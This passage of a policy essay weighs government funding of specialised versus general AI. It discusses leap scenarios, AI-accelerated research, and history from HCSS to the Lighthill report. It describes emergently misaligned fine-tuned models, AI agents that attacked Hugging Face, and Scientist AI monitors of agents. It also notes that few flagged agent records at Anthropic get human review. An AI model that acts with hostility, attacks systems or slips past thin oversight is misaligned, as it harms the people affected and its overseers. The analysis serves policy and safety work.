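Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward), offered an explanation for such results in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. He argued that AI researchers repeatedly try to build human knowledge of a subject into their systems. This helps at first and satisfies the researchers, but progress eventually stalls. Meanwhile computing becomes cheaper, and the field advances through general methods that can use it, chiefly search and learning. His examples included chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. *The Shape of Math To Come* (2025) applies the same lesson to mathematics and asks whether AI that reasons in ordinary language might eventually be enough for the whole subject.

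The history of o1-ioi fits Sutton's account well. Engineers wrote rules for choosing a program, and a model with more training learnt to choose without them. But Sutton was writing about general *methods*, which need not produce general *systems*. AlphaGo used search and learning, his two favoured methods, and could only play Go. An official can accept the bitter lesson in full and still fund specialised AI, as long as researchers use methods that improve with more data and computing.

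His lesson is also about the long run. A health service with an urgent problem may benefit from a specialised system for several years before a general one outperforms it. A method that learns from data needs suitable data, which somebody may first have to collect.

DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, a specialised system for predicting protein structure, won an international prediction contest in 2020 with accuracy that was often close to that of laboratory measurement. It had learnt from well over 100,000 structures that biologists had measured and deposited in a public archive over several decades.

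AlphaFold 2 starts by comparing a protein with related proteins from other species. If two of its amino acids tend to change together, they probably touch each other in the folded chain. The network estimates how each pair of amino acids is related and revises that estimate using the pair's relationships with each of the other amino acids, because the distances among any three points have to form a possible triangle. It then places the atoms in a way that does not depend on the protein's orientation. These features build facts about geometry and evolution into the network, so it does not have to learn them from examples.

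Its successor, AlphaFold 3, supports Sutton in one respect. In 2024 its designers removed much of the special treatment of rotation and trained the network on randomly rotated examples instead. The new version also covered DNA and many small molecules. The method had become more general, but the system still predicted only molecular structures.

Weather forecasting is similar. *Learning Skillful Medium-Range Global Weather Forecasting* (Lam and colleagues, 2023) introduced Google DeepMind's GraphCast, a model trained on 39 years of reconstructed global weather. GraphCast uses the current state of the atmosphere and its state six hours earlier to predict the next six hours, then repeats the step until it has a ten-day forecast. It beat the leading conventional forecast on about 90 per cent of 1,380 measures and took less than a minute on one specialised chip. The European Centre for Medium-Range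 Weather Forecasts, which produces that conventional forecast, began running its own AI system alongside it in 2025.

Several features of these fields favour specialised systems. Their data are structured, as coordinates or as temperatures and pressures on a grid, and very little of this exists as ordinary text. They also have a clear measure of error, because researchers can compare an atom's predicted position with its measured one, or today's forecast with tomorrow's weather. Researchers can therefore train the network directly on the result they want, whereas a ministry that wants "good advice" has no comparable measure to train on.

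The third feature is that physical laws limit the possible answers, so designers can build some of those limits into the model. Google's NeuralGCM, for instance, calculates large-scale air movements with conventional equations and learns the effects of smaller processes such as clouds. GraphCast has much less physics built in, which suggests that enough good data can partly replace built-in physics. Both approaches still need measurements, and GraphCast takes its starting conditions from a conventional forecasting centre.

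A general-purpose model can be useful in science without replacing specialised systems such as AlphaFold. It can read the literature, suggest a protein to examine, run AlphaFold and explain the result. A programme like the Genesis Mission can use both kinds of AI without first deciding which is better.

### Small models

Officials may also prefer a specialised system because it is cheap, fast or private. A hospital that runs a small model on its own computers does not have to send patients' records to a company, and an armed force can run one on a network with no outside connection. Medical training helps such models considerably. Warner and colleagues found that Baichuan-M2, a medical model with 32 billion parameters, beat some much larger general-purpose models.

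But a model can be small without being specialised, as Qwen3-8B's success in medicine shows. Running one's own model is also not always cheaper. Warner and colleagues estimate that the best general open-weight model in their tests cost more per question than the cheapest of the leading companies' models, partly because it produced over five times as much text as one of them. Secrecy is a stronger reason than cost for a government to run its own model, and it applies equally to specialised models and small general ones.

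Specialising can also make up for a model's small size when the task has a clear structure. *Achieving Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Reasoning via Simple and Unified Scaling* (2026) describes SU-01, a 30-billion-parameter model trained for mathematical contests. With extra computing time to search for proofs and correct them, it scored 35 points on the 2025 olympiad problems, the minimum for gold. It did best when it could turn a problem into coordinates, equations or another rigid form, and was less reliable on problems about arrangements and step-by-step processes that were hard to convert this way.

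### Specialised AI as the safer choice

Some people want governments to favour specialised AI because they consider it safer. Their argument becomes more urgent if general AI is near. These people believe that the worst dangers come from machines that pursue their own goals across many fields, and that we can have most of the benefits of AI without building such machines.

Eric Drexler, an engineer then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, developed one version in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He proposed that people could get the abilities associated with superintelligence from a large collection of AI services. Each service would use limited time and resources to do a bounded task, such as translating a document, designing a component or checking somebody else's design. Services would also develop new services, so the collection could grow to cover almost any work people wanted.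 No single machine would need a lasting goal or control over the rest.

Suppose a government wanted a new vaccine. One AI service would propose molecules, another would predict their side effects, and a third would plan the trials. People would choose among the proposals and decide whether to proceed. Together the services would be very capable, but each would stop when it had delivered its result.

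Drexler's forecast of how AI would develop has been partly right. Companies do sell AI as services, and many of these services handle one request at a time. But companies found it more effective to train one model broadly and direct it to different jobs than to build a separate system for each task. The boundaries he wanted therefore now depend on how people use the model, rather than on limits to what it can do.

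In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with dangerous technologies, argued that the great danger lies in AI systems that combine high levels of autonomy, generality and intelligence. A self-driving car is autonomous but does one job, and AlphaFold is extremely capable but neither autonomous nor general. People can usually control a system that lacks one of the three properties. Aguirre proposed limiting the computing power used to train and run AI, and imposing the heaviest legal liability for systems that combine all three properties, to give companies a reason to build tools instead.

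Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of deep learning, and his colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI" in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). It could be highly general but would have no aims. One part would form theories that might explain what people have observed, and give each a probability. The other part would use all the theories to answer questions, so its answers would reflect its uncertainty. The designers would train the machine to explain the world rather than to please people or achieve results.

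A Scientist AI could also supervise other systems. Before an AI agent carried out an action, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the action would cause serious harm, and other software would block the action if that probability were too high. The proposal is still a research programme, and nobody has shown that the method works at the scale of the leading models.

These proposals mainly seek to limit what a machine does on its own, rather than the range of tasks it can do, though they are often grouped together as the case for narrow AI. Bengio's machine could answer questions on any subject, and Aguirre would accept a general system that lacked autonomy. Obama took a similar view in September 2026, when he preferred less autonomous tools to agents. Besides moving money from general to specialised AI, a government persuaded by these proposals would have to stop specialised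 systems from acting without approval where the possible harm is great.

### Whether tools stay tools

The writer Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that it would be hard to keep AI limited to giving advice. A person has to read the advice and act on it, which is slow and expensive, so a competitor who lets the machine act will often win. In high-speed trading, for example, a trader who approved each transaction would be far too late.

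The same pressure applies to more ordinary work. If an AI system takes 1,000 small steps to repair a program and a person spends one minute approving each step, approval alone takes almost 17 hours. The person will soon be tempted to approve steps in batches, and then only the final result, so the tool can become an agent without anyone deciding to build one.

Branwen also argued that agents would become more intelligent than tools. A machine that can choose its own actions can look for the data it lacks, run an experiment, and spend longer on a hard question. OpenAI's programming models support his argument to some extent. Unlike a coding system confined to writing a single answer, o3 could run its own programs to help find its mistakes, and it learnt a way of checking its answers that engineers had previously had to design.

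His argument is strongest where speed decides the outcome and the user bears little of the risk. It is weaker in medicine, where a doctor may want references more than speed, and in protein research, where testing a prediction in the laboratory takes far longer than reading it. Governments can also change the incentives. If a company had to pay for all the harm its agents did, as Aguirre proposes, keeping a human check might cost it less than removing one. But a government cannot apply its liability law to foreign armed forces, so competition between states is harder to restrain than competition between firms.

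Bengio's design faces a related difficulty, because a machine with no goals can still answer the question "What should I do next to achieve this?" If somebody connects it to software that carries out each answer and asks again, the combined system acts as an agent. Safety would then depend on who had access to the machine and which questions it would answer.

Specialised AI can do great harm in its own field even if it never becomes general. In *Dual Use of Artificial-Intelligence-Powered Drug Discovery* (2022), Urbina and colleagues described a program their small American company used to design potential medicines. The program normally penalised molecules it predicted to be toxic, but for a security exercise the researchers made it reward toxicity instead. In less than six hours it generated 40,000 molecules that passed their threshold, including the nerve agent VX and other known chemical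 weapons.

The researchers did not make any of the molecules, and a design is only one part of a weapon. But the program was specialised by any definition, with no goals of its own and no ability to hold a conversation. Specialised AI is less likely than general AI to escape human control, but being specialised gives much less protection against a person who wants to misuse it. Limits on access and checks on who can buy the materials do more to prevent misuse than keeping the program narrow.

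### A general-purpose model adapted to one job

The comparisons involve two kinds of specialised AI. AlphaFold and GraphCast are purpose-built, meaning their designers trained them from the start on data from one field. Med-PaLM 2, MedGemma, o1-ioi and the finance ministry's program for drafting letters to taxpayers are adapted general-purpose models. A government that avoided general AI could still fund purpose-built systems, but it could get an adapted model only if somebody had first trained the general one.

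Adapting a model to one job can also change its behaviour far outside that job. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant gave users code with security flaws and did not tell them about the flaws. On a selected set of questions unrelated to programming, the resulting model gave harmful or hostile answers about a fifth of the time, such as that AI should enslave people. The researchers did not see this effect in a model trained on similar code that the user had requested for a class on security.

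The experiment shows that testers need to look beyond the job a model was adapted for. It does not show that ordinary adaptation is dangerous, because few ministries would train a model on deliberately flawed code. Testers of the finance ministry's program would need to check both its replies to taxpayers and what it does when a clerk asks for something else. They could make their task easier by limiting the software around the model. A program that can draft letters but cannot send them, search the internet or open other files is specialised in the actions it can take, even if the model inside it is not specialised.

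The ministry would also have to decide how much to invest in each adaptation. Its specially trained model may fall behind the next general-purpose one, as o1-ioi did. But its collection of taxpayers' questions, approved replies and known mistakes would remain useful, because engineers could use it to adapt and test the new model. BloombergGPT's developers could likewise reuse their financial archive. If the ministry relied on a model hosted by a company and the company withdrew it, the ministry would need its collection sooner than expected.

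## The risk that a gradual strategy is overtaken by a leap

A ministry follows a gradual strategy when it fits AI into the jobs it already does and updates that AI as new models come out. It assumes that its jobs and structure will stay much as they are. In 2017, in work funded by the Dutch defence ministry, De Spiegeleire and colleagues at HCSS warned armed forces not to rely on that assumption. They found most thinking about AI in defence "incremental in nature", with planners picturing future forces that looked like today's and did much the same things with similar equipment.

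### HCSS's advice to smaller states

HCSS set out the alternatives in a table of three levels of AI (narrow, general and superintelligent) against four layers of defence. The innermost layer is the fighting forces. Around them are the ministry that supports them, the other parts of government that deal with security, and an "ecosystem" of outside organisations and people who could help to achieve the same goals. HCSS gave this advice for narrow and general AI:

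| Layer of defence | Narrow AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| Armed forces | Monitor the leaders and buy opportunistically | Review whether the present structure of the forces is robust |
| Defence ministry | Identify short-term challenges and opportunities | Identify long-term challenges and opportunities |
| Government as a whole | Identify short-term challenges and opportunities | Identify long-term challenges and opportunities |
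| Wider ecosystem | Explore new niches | Explore new niches |

For superintelligence, it recommended discussions with everyone concerned and, in the outermost layer, a fundamental rethink of defence.

Most planners were working in one cell, narrow AI for today's armed forces, which HCSS thought was poor value for a smaller state. Military equipment keeps getting more expensive. The study quotes Norman Augustine's 1979 joke that by 2054 the entire American defence budget would buy just one tactical aircraft. Secrecy and the small number of suppliers push prices up further. The United States was going to spend heavily on this kind of AI anyway, and its systems would probably still be better value than anything a smaller European country could develop. HCSS therefore advised such countries to benefit from the leaders' research, buy when a good opportunity arose, and put more of their own effort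 into the other cells.

One of HCSS's examples from the outermost layer was the Redirect Method, a project by Google's Jigsaw unit. When people searched for phrases popular with supporters of the Islamic State, they saw advertisements that led to videos by former extremists and clerics critical of the group. In about two months the method drew more than 300,000 people to the videos, and searchers clicked on the advertisements three or four times as often as on typical ones. These figures measure clicks and viewing but not whether anyone changed their mind. The method uses narrow AI, so HCSS was recommending new uses of AI as much as a new kind of AI.

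The cost argument is weaker for software than for aircraft. HCSS pointed out that a smaller state cannot build an advanced fighter jet but can apply openly available deep-learning programs. Some of those programs could also help today's armed forces at low cost.

HCSS made a better argument, based on how long military equipment stays in service. Using Müller and Bostrom's survey, it observed that human-level AI might well arrive while ships and aircraft then entering service were still in use. A force that buys a ship to use for 30 years is therefore making at least an implicit assumption about how AI will develop over that period.

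HCSS also considered whether enthusiasm for AI would collapse, as it had twice before. It thought this less likely than continued progress towards a tipping point, because many rich companies were now paying for the research and publishing much of it openly. But it listed events that could speed up or slow progress, such as a breakthrough in neuroscience or reaching the physical limits of computer chips, and said it did not know which would happen.

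Its last recommendation was to start thinking about superintelligence and talk to those already studying it, which might also open a new channel of communication with China and Russia. It did not recommend that smaller states build general AI, but it did recommend that they give new ideas without powerful supporters a chance against large established programmes. In a defence ministry, many officials will argue for a frigate, but perhaps none will argue for research on a machine that doesn't exist.

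### The argument in premises

HCSS was mainly criticising organisations for planning too narrowly. People who want governments to fund research on general AI now can turn its warning into a more definite argument:

1. A leap in AI is possible within the planning period.
2. It would destroy much of the value of gradual improvements.
3. A government that started late could not catch up.
4. Research begun early would leave the government better off when the leap came.

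A leap is an advance so large and fast that plans based on the earlier trend become obsolete before anyone can change them. Whether an advance is a leap therefore depends partly on who is planning. A much better model every six months is routine for a software company but may be a leap for a navy.

A leap is hard to rule out, but the second premise holds for only some gains. A hospital's sepsis alarm saves as many patients after a leap as before, even if a better alarm becomes available. A system for finding submarines is valuable only while it can find the submarines an enemy has, so a rival's advance can make it worthless. The premise therefore applies much more to defence than to health or science. Even in defence, trained staff and well-kept data usually remain useful after the technology changes.

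The third and fourth premises depend on what causes the leap. It could come from an unexpected technique, a rival who gets far ahead, or AI that speeds up AI research, and each calls for different preparation.

### An unexpected technique

Neither deep learning nor the network design behind language models gave its inventors a lasting monopoly. Google's researchers described that design in a public paper, and companies in several countries built on it. If the next important technique also appears in a public paper, a government that did not develop it can still use it.

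A method that could produce a leap is hard to recognise. JASON overlooked the importance of the training method behind language models, so reading the papers is not enough. A government needs researchers who understand a new method well enough to test it at a larger scale. It can't fund a technique that nobody has thought of, but it can support people with different ideas about how intelligence works, including critics of the leading approach. The risk of a leap is therefore a reason to fund broad basic research rather than a large project built around a single design.

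It can be hard to identify a leap even after it has happened. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* analyses the jump in measured ability that came with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. One explanation is that the model was larger than its predecessors, in which case later models may return to a slower pace. Anthropic may also tune its models more closely to its own internal tests, which would make Anthropic's scores higher than those from independent testing by Epoch AI, a research institute that combines the results of many tests in its Epoch Capabilities Index. An official could not have known on the day of the announcement whether the jump was a leap.

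### A rival's lead

A government may also find that another state is much further ahead than it thought. HCSS suggested that a vivid demonstration that human-level AI was possible or close could start a race like the space race that followed the Soviet Union's launch of Sputnik in 1957.

The United States landed people on the Moon twelve years after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, so Sputnik is poor evidence that latecomers can't catch up. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb only four years after the United States. Both latecomers spent enormous sums and already had excellent scientists and engineers. These cases better support a modest version of the fourth premise, that a government should keep the people it would need to catch up, than the claim that catching up is impossible.

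The leading AI companies are also fairly close together. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI, 2026) reported scores from the Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. In March 2026 Anthropic led with 1,503 points, while the Chinese companies Alibaba and DeepSeek had 1,449 and 1,424. Anthropic's 79-point lead over DeepSeek is real but not overwhelming, since the standard formula for such ratings implies that voters would prefer its model's answer about 61 per cent of the time.

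The same report is less reassuring for states that plan to rely on open-weight models, which anyone can download. The best closed model led the best open-weight one by 3.3 per cent, up from 0.5 per cent in August 2024. The Arena also measures only which answers people prefer, and only for models that companies make available to voters. A rival could be level on everyday questions and well ahead in attacking computer networks, or could keep its best model secret. HCSS advises buying from the leaders, but a leader with a decisive military advantage has little reason to sell it.

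### AI that speeds up AI research

Catching up would be hardest if AI were doing much of the work of improving AI. A company with the best model could use it to produce the next one sooner, and its lead would grow.

Raj, in *AI is now building AI*, reports Anthropic's published figures, according to which its model Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February 2026. The figures use a scale devised by Epoch AI, which runs from AL0, where AI has no part in the work, to AL5, where AI does all of it without a person. At AL3 the AI "collaborates", doing large pieces of work under close direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. More than 90 per cent of the work was at AL3 or above, and none of the areas Anthropic measured had reached AL5.

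Anthropic made the measurement itself, and Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that it used internal work records, including Slack messages. Even if the figure is accurate, it measures a share of work, not the speed of research. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) summarises the company's August risk report, in which Anthropic judged that AI had made its research significantly faster but did not believe the research was moving twice as fast as it would without AI.

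Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, explains how both statements can be true. Speeding up one part of a job helps only until the other parts take up most of the time. Suppose that 26 per cent of Anthropic's working time goes on tasks that Claude leads, that the tasks are done one after another, and that Claude does its share instantly. The remaining 74 per cent still takes as long as before, so the research is only about 35 per cent faster. To double the pace, Claude would have to do half the work instantly. The Decoder reports that human review of code has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic.

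Claims about individual workers need similar caution. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* notes that people use AI for low-value tasks they would otherwise have skipped, which can make them look more productive than they are. It suggests that progress would probably be much faster if the larger estimates of the benefit were right, and that better measurements could settle much of the disagreement.

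AI models have quickly become better at doing research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes CORE-Bench, a test in which a model receives a published paper's code and data and must reproduce the results. Models succeeded about 20 per cent of the time in 2024 and had nearly mastered the test fifteen months later.

Economists have tried to work out how strong the effect would have to be to keep itself going. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, start with algorithmic efficiency, which rises when developers can reach the same ability with less computing. Greater efficiency produces more capable AI, and more capable AI helps researchers find further improvements. But improvements may also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Progress accelerates by itself, with the number of researchers and the amount of computing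 power held fixed, if

*a* + *b* × *c* > 1.

The term *a* is the percentage change in the rate of improvement when efficiency is already 1 per cent higher. In industries from farming to semiconductors, *a* is well below 1 because new ideas get harder to find. The term *b* measures the effect of AI on research, as the percentage change in the rate of improvement when AI becomes 1 per cent more capable. The term *c* is the percentage change in AI's capabilities when efficiency rises by 1 per cent. With invented values of 0.4 for *a*, 0.5 for *b* and 0.8 for *c*, the total *a* + *bc* is 0.8 and progress gradually slows. If AI became twice as useful to researchers, *b* would be 1 and the total 1.2, so progress would speed up.

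Cunningham and colleagues estimate from existing data that a self-sustaining acceleration in AI progress would require AI to raise research productivity by at least 15 per cent for every extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index. They put the actual figure since the launch of coding agents at around 9 per cent, which only partly offsets the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. They call the calculation rough and think the figure is rising, so they do not rule out such an acceleration in the near future.

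Even an acceleration might not last. AI is likely to improve some parts of model development much more than others, which Cunningham and colleagues expect to produce "growth spurts". Suppose training a model involves two steps that use equal amounts of computing, and AI can improve only one of them. Cutting that step's computing to a tenth reduces the total by 45 per cent, but eliminating the step would reduce it by only half. Progress then stalls until somebody improves the other step. Shortages of data, chips for experiments, or people with good judgement could also stall progress.

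The acceleration could also be narrow. AI might become extremely good at work whose results software can check, such as making programs run faster, without improving nearly as much at diplomacy or nursing. This complicates the choice between specialised and general AI, because a leap might begin with a system that is good at little besides AI research.

But an acceleration can upset a government's plans even if it does not sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues hold people and computing power fixed to isolate the effect of AI, whereas companies are adding both. The Decoder describes three futures that Anthropic considers possible: the trend stalls, people keep control of research while AI makes them far more productive, or AI improves itself without them. Anthropic thinks it is on the second path, on which a company of 100 people might do the work of at least 10,000. For a defence ministry,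 a rival company that productive would be a leap even if people still made every important decision.

Political decisions could slow AI development, but a government cannot count on it. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called in September 2026 for a slower pace, while Trump dismissed the fears as "a hoax" and rejected new rules.

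### The objection from diffusion

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that a country's advantage comes from diffusion, the spread of a technology into everyday use. He rejects the assumption that nations gain most by being first. *Jeffrey Ding on the Diffusion of AI Technology* (Wang, 2025) records his view that the leaders of past industrial revolutions spread general-purpose technologies across their whole economies and had not necessarily monopolised the newest inventions.

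A general-purpose technology, such as electricity, has so many uses that almost every industry can adopt it. In China Leadership Monitor's *CLM Insights Interview with Jeffrey Ding*, Ding explains that technologies have a major effect only when they reach the people who might use them. During the second industrial revolution, for example, Germany led in chemicals, but the United States gained more by spreading machine tools and the skill to use them through its factories. Ding therefore considers schools and training programmes that produce many competent engineers more important than a small group of brilliant inventors.

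The Foundation for American Innovation compares the view Ding opposes to a sprint, in which a country pioneers new technologies and surges ahead in a few leading industries. In Ding's account, the contest is closer to a marathon. If he is right, a government can be late to invent general AI and still do well, which removes the third premise of the leap argument. Mitre of RAND made a similar point about military innovation.

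Ding's theory supports spending on the adoption of general-purpose models, which is different from both building general AI and funding one narrow system after another. He considers a wide range of uses important, and general-purpose models have that range. A sepsis alarm or a program that plays Go has too few uses to change a whole economy, so his argument does not favour specialised AI.

A defender of the leap argument can reply that Ding's cases took place over decades. Factories had to buy machines and train workers, so latecomers had time to copy the leader. AI may spread faster because it is software, and it may supply some of the skills that adopters lack. It is also unclear how well a theory based on a few industrial revolutions applies to a technology that helps to improve itself.

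Another reply is that Ding explains economic power, which depends on the work of millions of people, while an attack can depend on very few. A state that used AI to disable a rival's communications would not first need to spread AI through its farms and factories. A policy based on diffusion also depends on access to the technology, through either a reliable supplier or some ability to make it at home.

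These replies limit Ding's conclusion more than they refute it. Most of what governments hope to gain from AI, in health, schools, tax offices and the economy, requires wide adoption. The risk of a sudden attack may justify moving money away from work on adoption in defence, but it does not justify doing so in every ministry.

### AI as normal technology

In their April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor, computer scientists known for criticising exaggerated claims about AI, doubt that such a leap is likely. By "normal" they mean that people should not think of AI as "akin to a separate species" (quoted in Berkman Klein Center, 2025), not that it is unimportant. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too.

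Their argument rests on the difference between what a model can do and what people do with it. Narayanan separates invention, innovation and diffusion in his slides, also called *AI as Normal Technology*. Researchers first invent a method, such as the large language model. Companies then turn it into a product, such as a program that helps people write code. Individuals try it, and eventually organisations change how they work to make good use of it. Each step takes its own time, and there is a big gap between models and products, so a test of a model doesn't show whether the product will be useful.

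On this view, an invention can arrive suddenly but take effect slowly. A model might pass every medical examination this year, but hospitals would still have to test it, settle who is liable for its mistakes, connect it to their records and retrain their staff. Aalborg University summarises the expected result as gradual change over decades, during which existing institutions can keep AI under human control. In a later article, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that general AI is not a milestone, because no level of ability would trigger sudden effects. They also consider the usual concept of superintelligence incoherent, so they would presumably see little use in HCSS's final recommendation.

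This argument is strong for benefits but works less well for harm. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 without any organisation having to adopt them first, and neither hospital procedures nor liability rules prevented the attack. Slow adoption delays a technology's benefits in careful organisations, but one careless or hostile user can cause damage immediately. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that defenders can also use AI, as Hugging Face did, and that the damage was limited.

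Adoption has also been very fast inside the AI companies. If Anthropic's figures are right, Claude went from leading almost none of the company's research to leading a quarter of it in six months. These companies have unusually skilled staff, few regulations to satisfy and work that software can often check, so their experience is a poor guide to how quickly hospitals will adopt AI. But an acceleration of AI research would begin in these companies.

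The practical disagreement is smaller than the theoretical one. Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* makes reducing uncertainty a leading aim of policy and recommends resilience as the main approach to catastrophic risks. Resilience means that hospitals, power stations and computer networks can withstand and recover from an attack, whatever its cause. A ministry that feared a leap would also want resilience, along with better evidence about what AI can do, which would reduce uncertainty. The two sides differ mainly over whether to spend anything on controlling machines far more capable than people.

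### Watching now and switching later

A government unsure about the leap argument might put all its research money into specialised AI, watch for signs of a leap, and switch to general AI if it sees them. This keeps the gains from specialised AI without assuming they will last. It depends on noticing the signs in time, as does Obama's idea of having somebody close to the power cord.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a country spends its whole budget on specialised AI. It gets 100 units of benefit if no leap occurs, but only 20 if one does, because most of the work loses its value. If it instead spends 80 per cent on specialised AI and 20 per cent on preparing for general AI, it gets 90 units without a leap and 60 with one. Let *p* be the chance of a leap.

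| Policy | Benefit without a leap | Benefit with a leap | Expected benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| All specialised | 100 | 20 | 100 − 80*p* |
| 80/20 split | 90 | 60 | 90 − 30*p* |
| All specialised, with monitoring | 100 | 40 on average | 100 − 60*p* |

Without monitoring, the split is better when 90 − 30*p* is greater than 100 − 80*p*, which is true when the chance of a leap exceeds 20 per cent. The split yields 10 units less than the alternative if there is no leap and 40 more if there is one, so it can be the better choice even when a leap is fairly unlikely.

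Suppose that monitoring gives the country a 50 per cent chance of switching in time, and that a country that switches in time also gets 60. If a leap occurs, the country gets either 60 or 20, which averages 40. The split is now better only when the chance of a leap exceeds one third. Monitoring is therefore a partial substitute for early research. If it gave a 90 per cent chance of switching in time, the threshold would rise to about 71 per cent, and a country that could always switch in time would have no reason to split its budget.

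The result depends just as heavily on the fourth premise. If the early research were less useful and the split yielded only 40 after a leap, the threshold without monitoring would also be one third. If the research were useless and the split yielded 20, the split would not be worthwhile at any probability of a leap below certainty. Anyone who wants early funding for general AI therefore has to explain both what the money would achieve and how likely a leap is.

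A minister who could accept a benefit of 60 but not one of 20 might choose the split at a much lower chance of a leap than a comparison of averages would justify. The example also assumes that this chance is fixed, but a government that joined a race to build general AI could increase it. Spending the 20 per cent on control, testing and trained staff would avoid this.

The 50 per cent chance of switching in time may be too high. By the time the government decides to hire, the best researchers may already work at AI companies. Research on reliability and control is also slow. A government could switch much faster if it already had a small team working on the problem, so in practice the choice is rarely between monitoring and a split. That team would also be the most likely to understand the signs of a leap.

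### Signs worth acting on

A company's announcement that it has built general AI would be poor evidence of a leap, since companies define the term as they like. A record score on one test is better evidence, but it may reflect a larger model or training aimed at that test. There would be good reason to think the trend has changed if a sudden improvement continued through the next few models and independent testers confirmed it on several kinds of work.

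For AI research itself, governments could use measures that Cunningham and colleagues want companies to publish. These include how fast algorithmic efficiency is growing, how companies divide their research spending between people and computing, and what share of technical advances AI produces. Present estimates are too uncertain to provide a warning. Two that cover the whole process of developing a model put the growth of algorithmic efficiency at 3.5 and 10 times a year, a gap so wide that even a doubling of the rate could go unnoticed. Better data might show whether AI's contribution was moving from 9 per cent per point towards 15. A first area of research reaching AL5, or a pace of research that stayed at twice what it would be without AI, would also be warning signs.

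The signs of a rival's lead would be different. Testers might find a widening gap in one militarily important skill, or a leading foreign laboratory might stop publishing its work or selling its best models. Either could have an innocent explanation, and secrecy is particularly hard to interpret because the laboratory may be hiding a failure.

Much of this evidence is inside companies, where people see only a small part of it. According to Raj, Anthropic had around 30,000 AI agents working on research and engineering at any one time in August 2026. Its monitoring software flags roughly 100,000 records of their activity each week, and people look at about 50 of the most urgent. An official who waits for a company's staff to notice something is relying on how those records are selected.

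A warning sign is useful only if officials have already decided how they will respond to it. They could agree that a sustained doubling in the pace of AI research would release money for research on controlling AI and require new tests of the computer networks that the armed forces depend on. Agreeing on this beforehand would spare them an argument about whether a system was really general AI when they needed to act quickly.

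### The AI Futures Steering Committee

Congress has given the Pentagon part of this job. In December 2025, DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* (2025) described a clause in the annual defence policy bill that would require a committee of senior officials and officers to study the military implications of general AI. Senator Mike Rounds's earlier bill, published by the U.S. Congress in July 2025, called it the Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee. The final name, Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee, is vaguer, but general AI remained part of the committee's work.

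The clause became law on 18 December 2025, according to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025). It gave the defence secretary until 1 April 2026 to establish the committee, which must meet quarterly and report to Congress by 31 January 2027. Its members must analyse where AI is heading and write policies for adopting and controlling advanced systems, including those that approach general AI. Lawfare adds that they must assess how far adversaries are likely to get and what threats could follow. The advocacy group ARI says the committee's analysis should cover timelines for general AI.

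This mandate covers both monitoring and preparation, without requiring the Pentagon to build general AI or believe that a leap is near. It also brings the subject to senior people who can change plans, an audience that HCSS thought new ideas in defence ministries often lacked.

The timetable suits a slow change better than a leap. A committee meeting quarterly would have met only twice during the six months of rapid change in Anthropic's research, and the attack on Hugging Face began and ended well within one quarter. Congress sets defence spending year by year, so the first annual budget it can readily adjust in response to the committee's report starts in October 2027. If the committee saw convincing signs of a leap before then, the Pentagon would need money and staff it could move without waiting for that budget.

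## What earlier government bets on AI produced

Governments have had to choose between practical and ambitious AI research before. Since about 1970, British, American and Japanese officials have cut back open-ended work in favour of applications, spent heavily on broad programmes, and occasionally made small grants that mattered more than either approach.

### The Lighthill report

In the early 1970s Britain's Science Research Council, the main public funder of university science, worried that AI researchers were not delivering what they had promised. It asked Sir James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician, to review the field. According to the Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025), the Council wanted an outsider's unbiased view, but it was also concerned about cost, because the main research centres at Edinburgh and Sussex were asking for expensive American computers. Agar (2020), in *What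 is science for?*, shows that the Council gave Lighthill a preliminary steer. Lighthill had also believed throughout his career that the best research stays close to practical problems, so his conclusions were not very surprising.

Lighthill spent 39 working days on *Artificial Intelligence: A General Survey*, in which he offered to describe "how AI appears to a lay person after two months" of reading and discussion. He divided the field into practical automation, the study of the brain with computers, and a bridge between them that consisted largely of building robots. He found disappointments in all three but thought automation and brain research worth pursuing, and he was harshest about the robots. The robot builders' work was the closest thing at the time to research on general AI, because they were trying to combine seeing, planning and acting in one machine, so Lighthill was in effect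 advising the Council to prefer specialised AI.

Lighthill's main technical argument concerned the "combinatorial explosion". Many programs of the time solved problems by searching through possible sequences of steps. With ten choices at each step, there are ten billion sequences of ten steps, and a computer ten times faster can search only one step further in the same time. Lighthill thought researchers did better when they used knowledge of a particular subject. He had chaired the steering committee of a map-making unit, and he wrote that good results with scientific databases depended on "detailed study of the data's special characteristics". Obama's officials took much the same view of narrow problems in 2016.

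John McCarthy of Stanford, one of the founders of AI, criticised Lighthill's report in his *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, pointing out that Lighthill claimed no previous acquaintance with the field and cited no specific papers. McCarthy later added that AI researchers had recognised the combinatorial explosion from the beginning.

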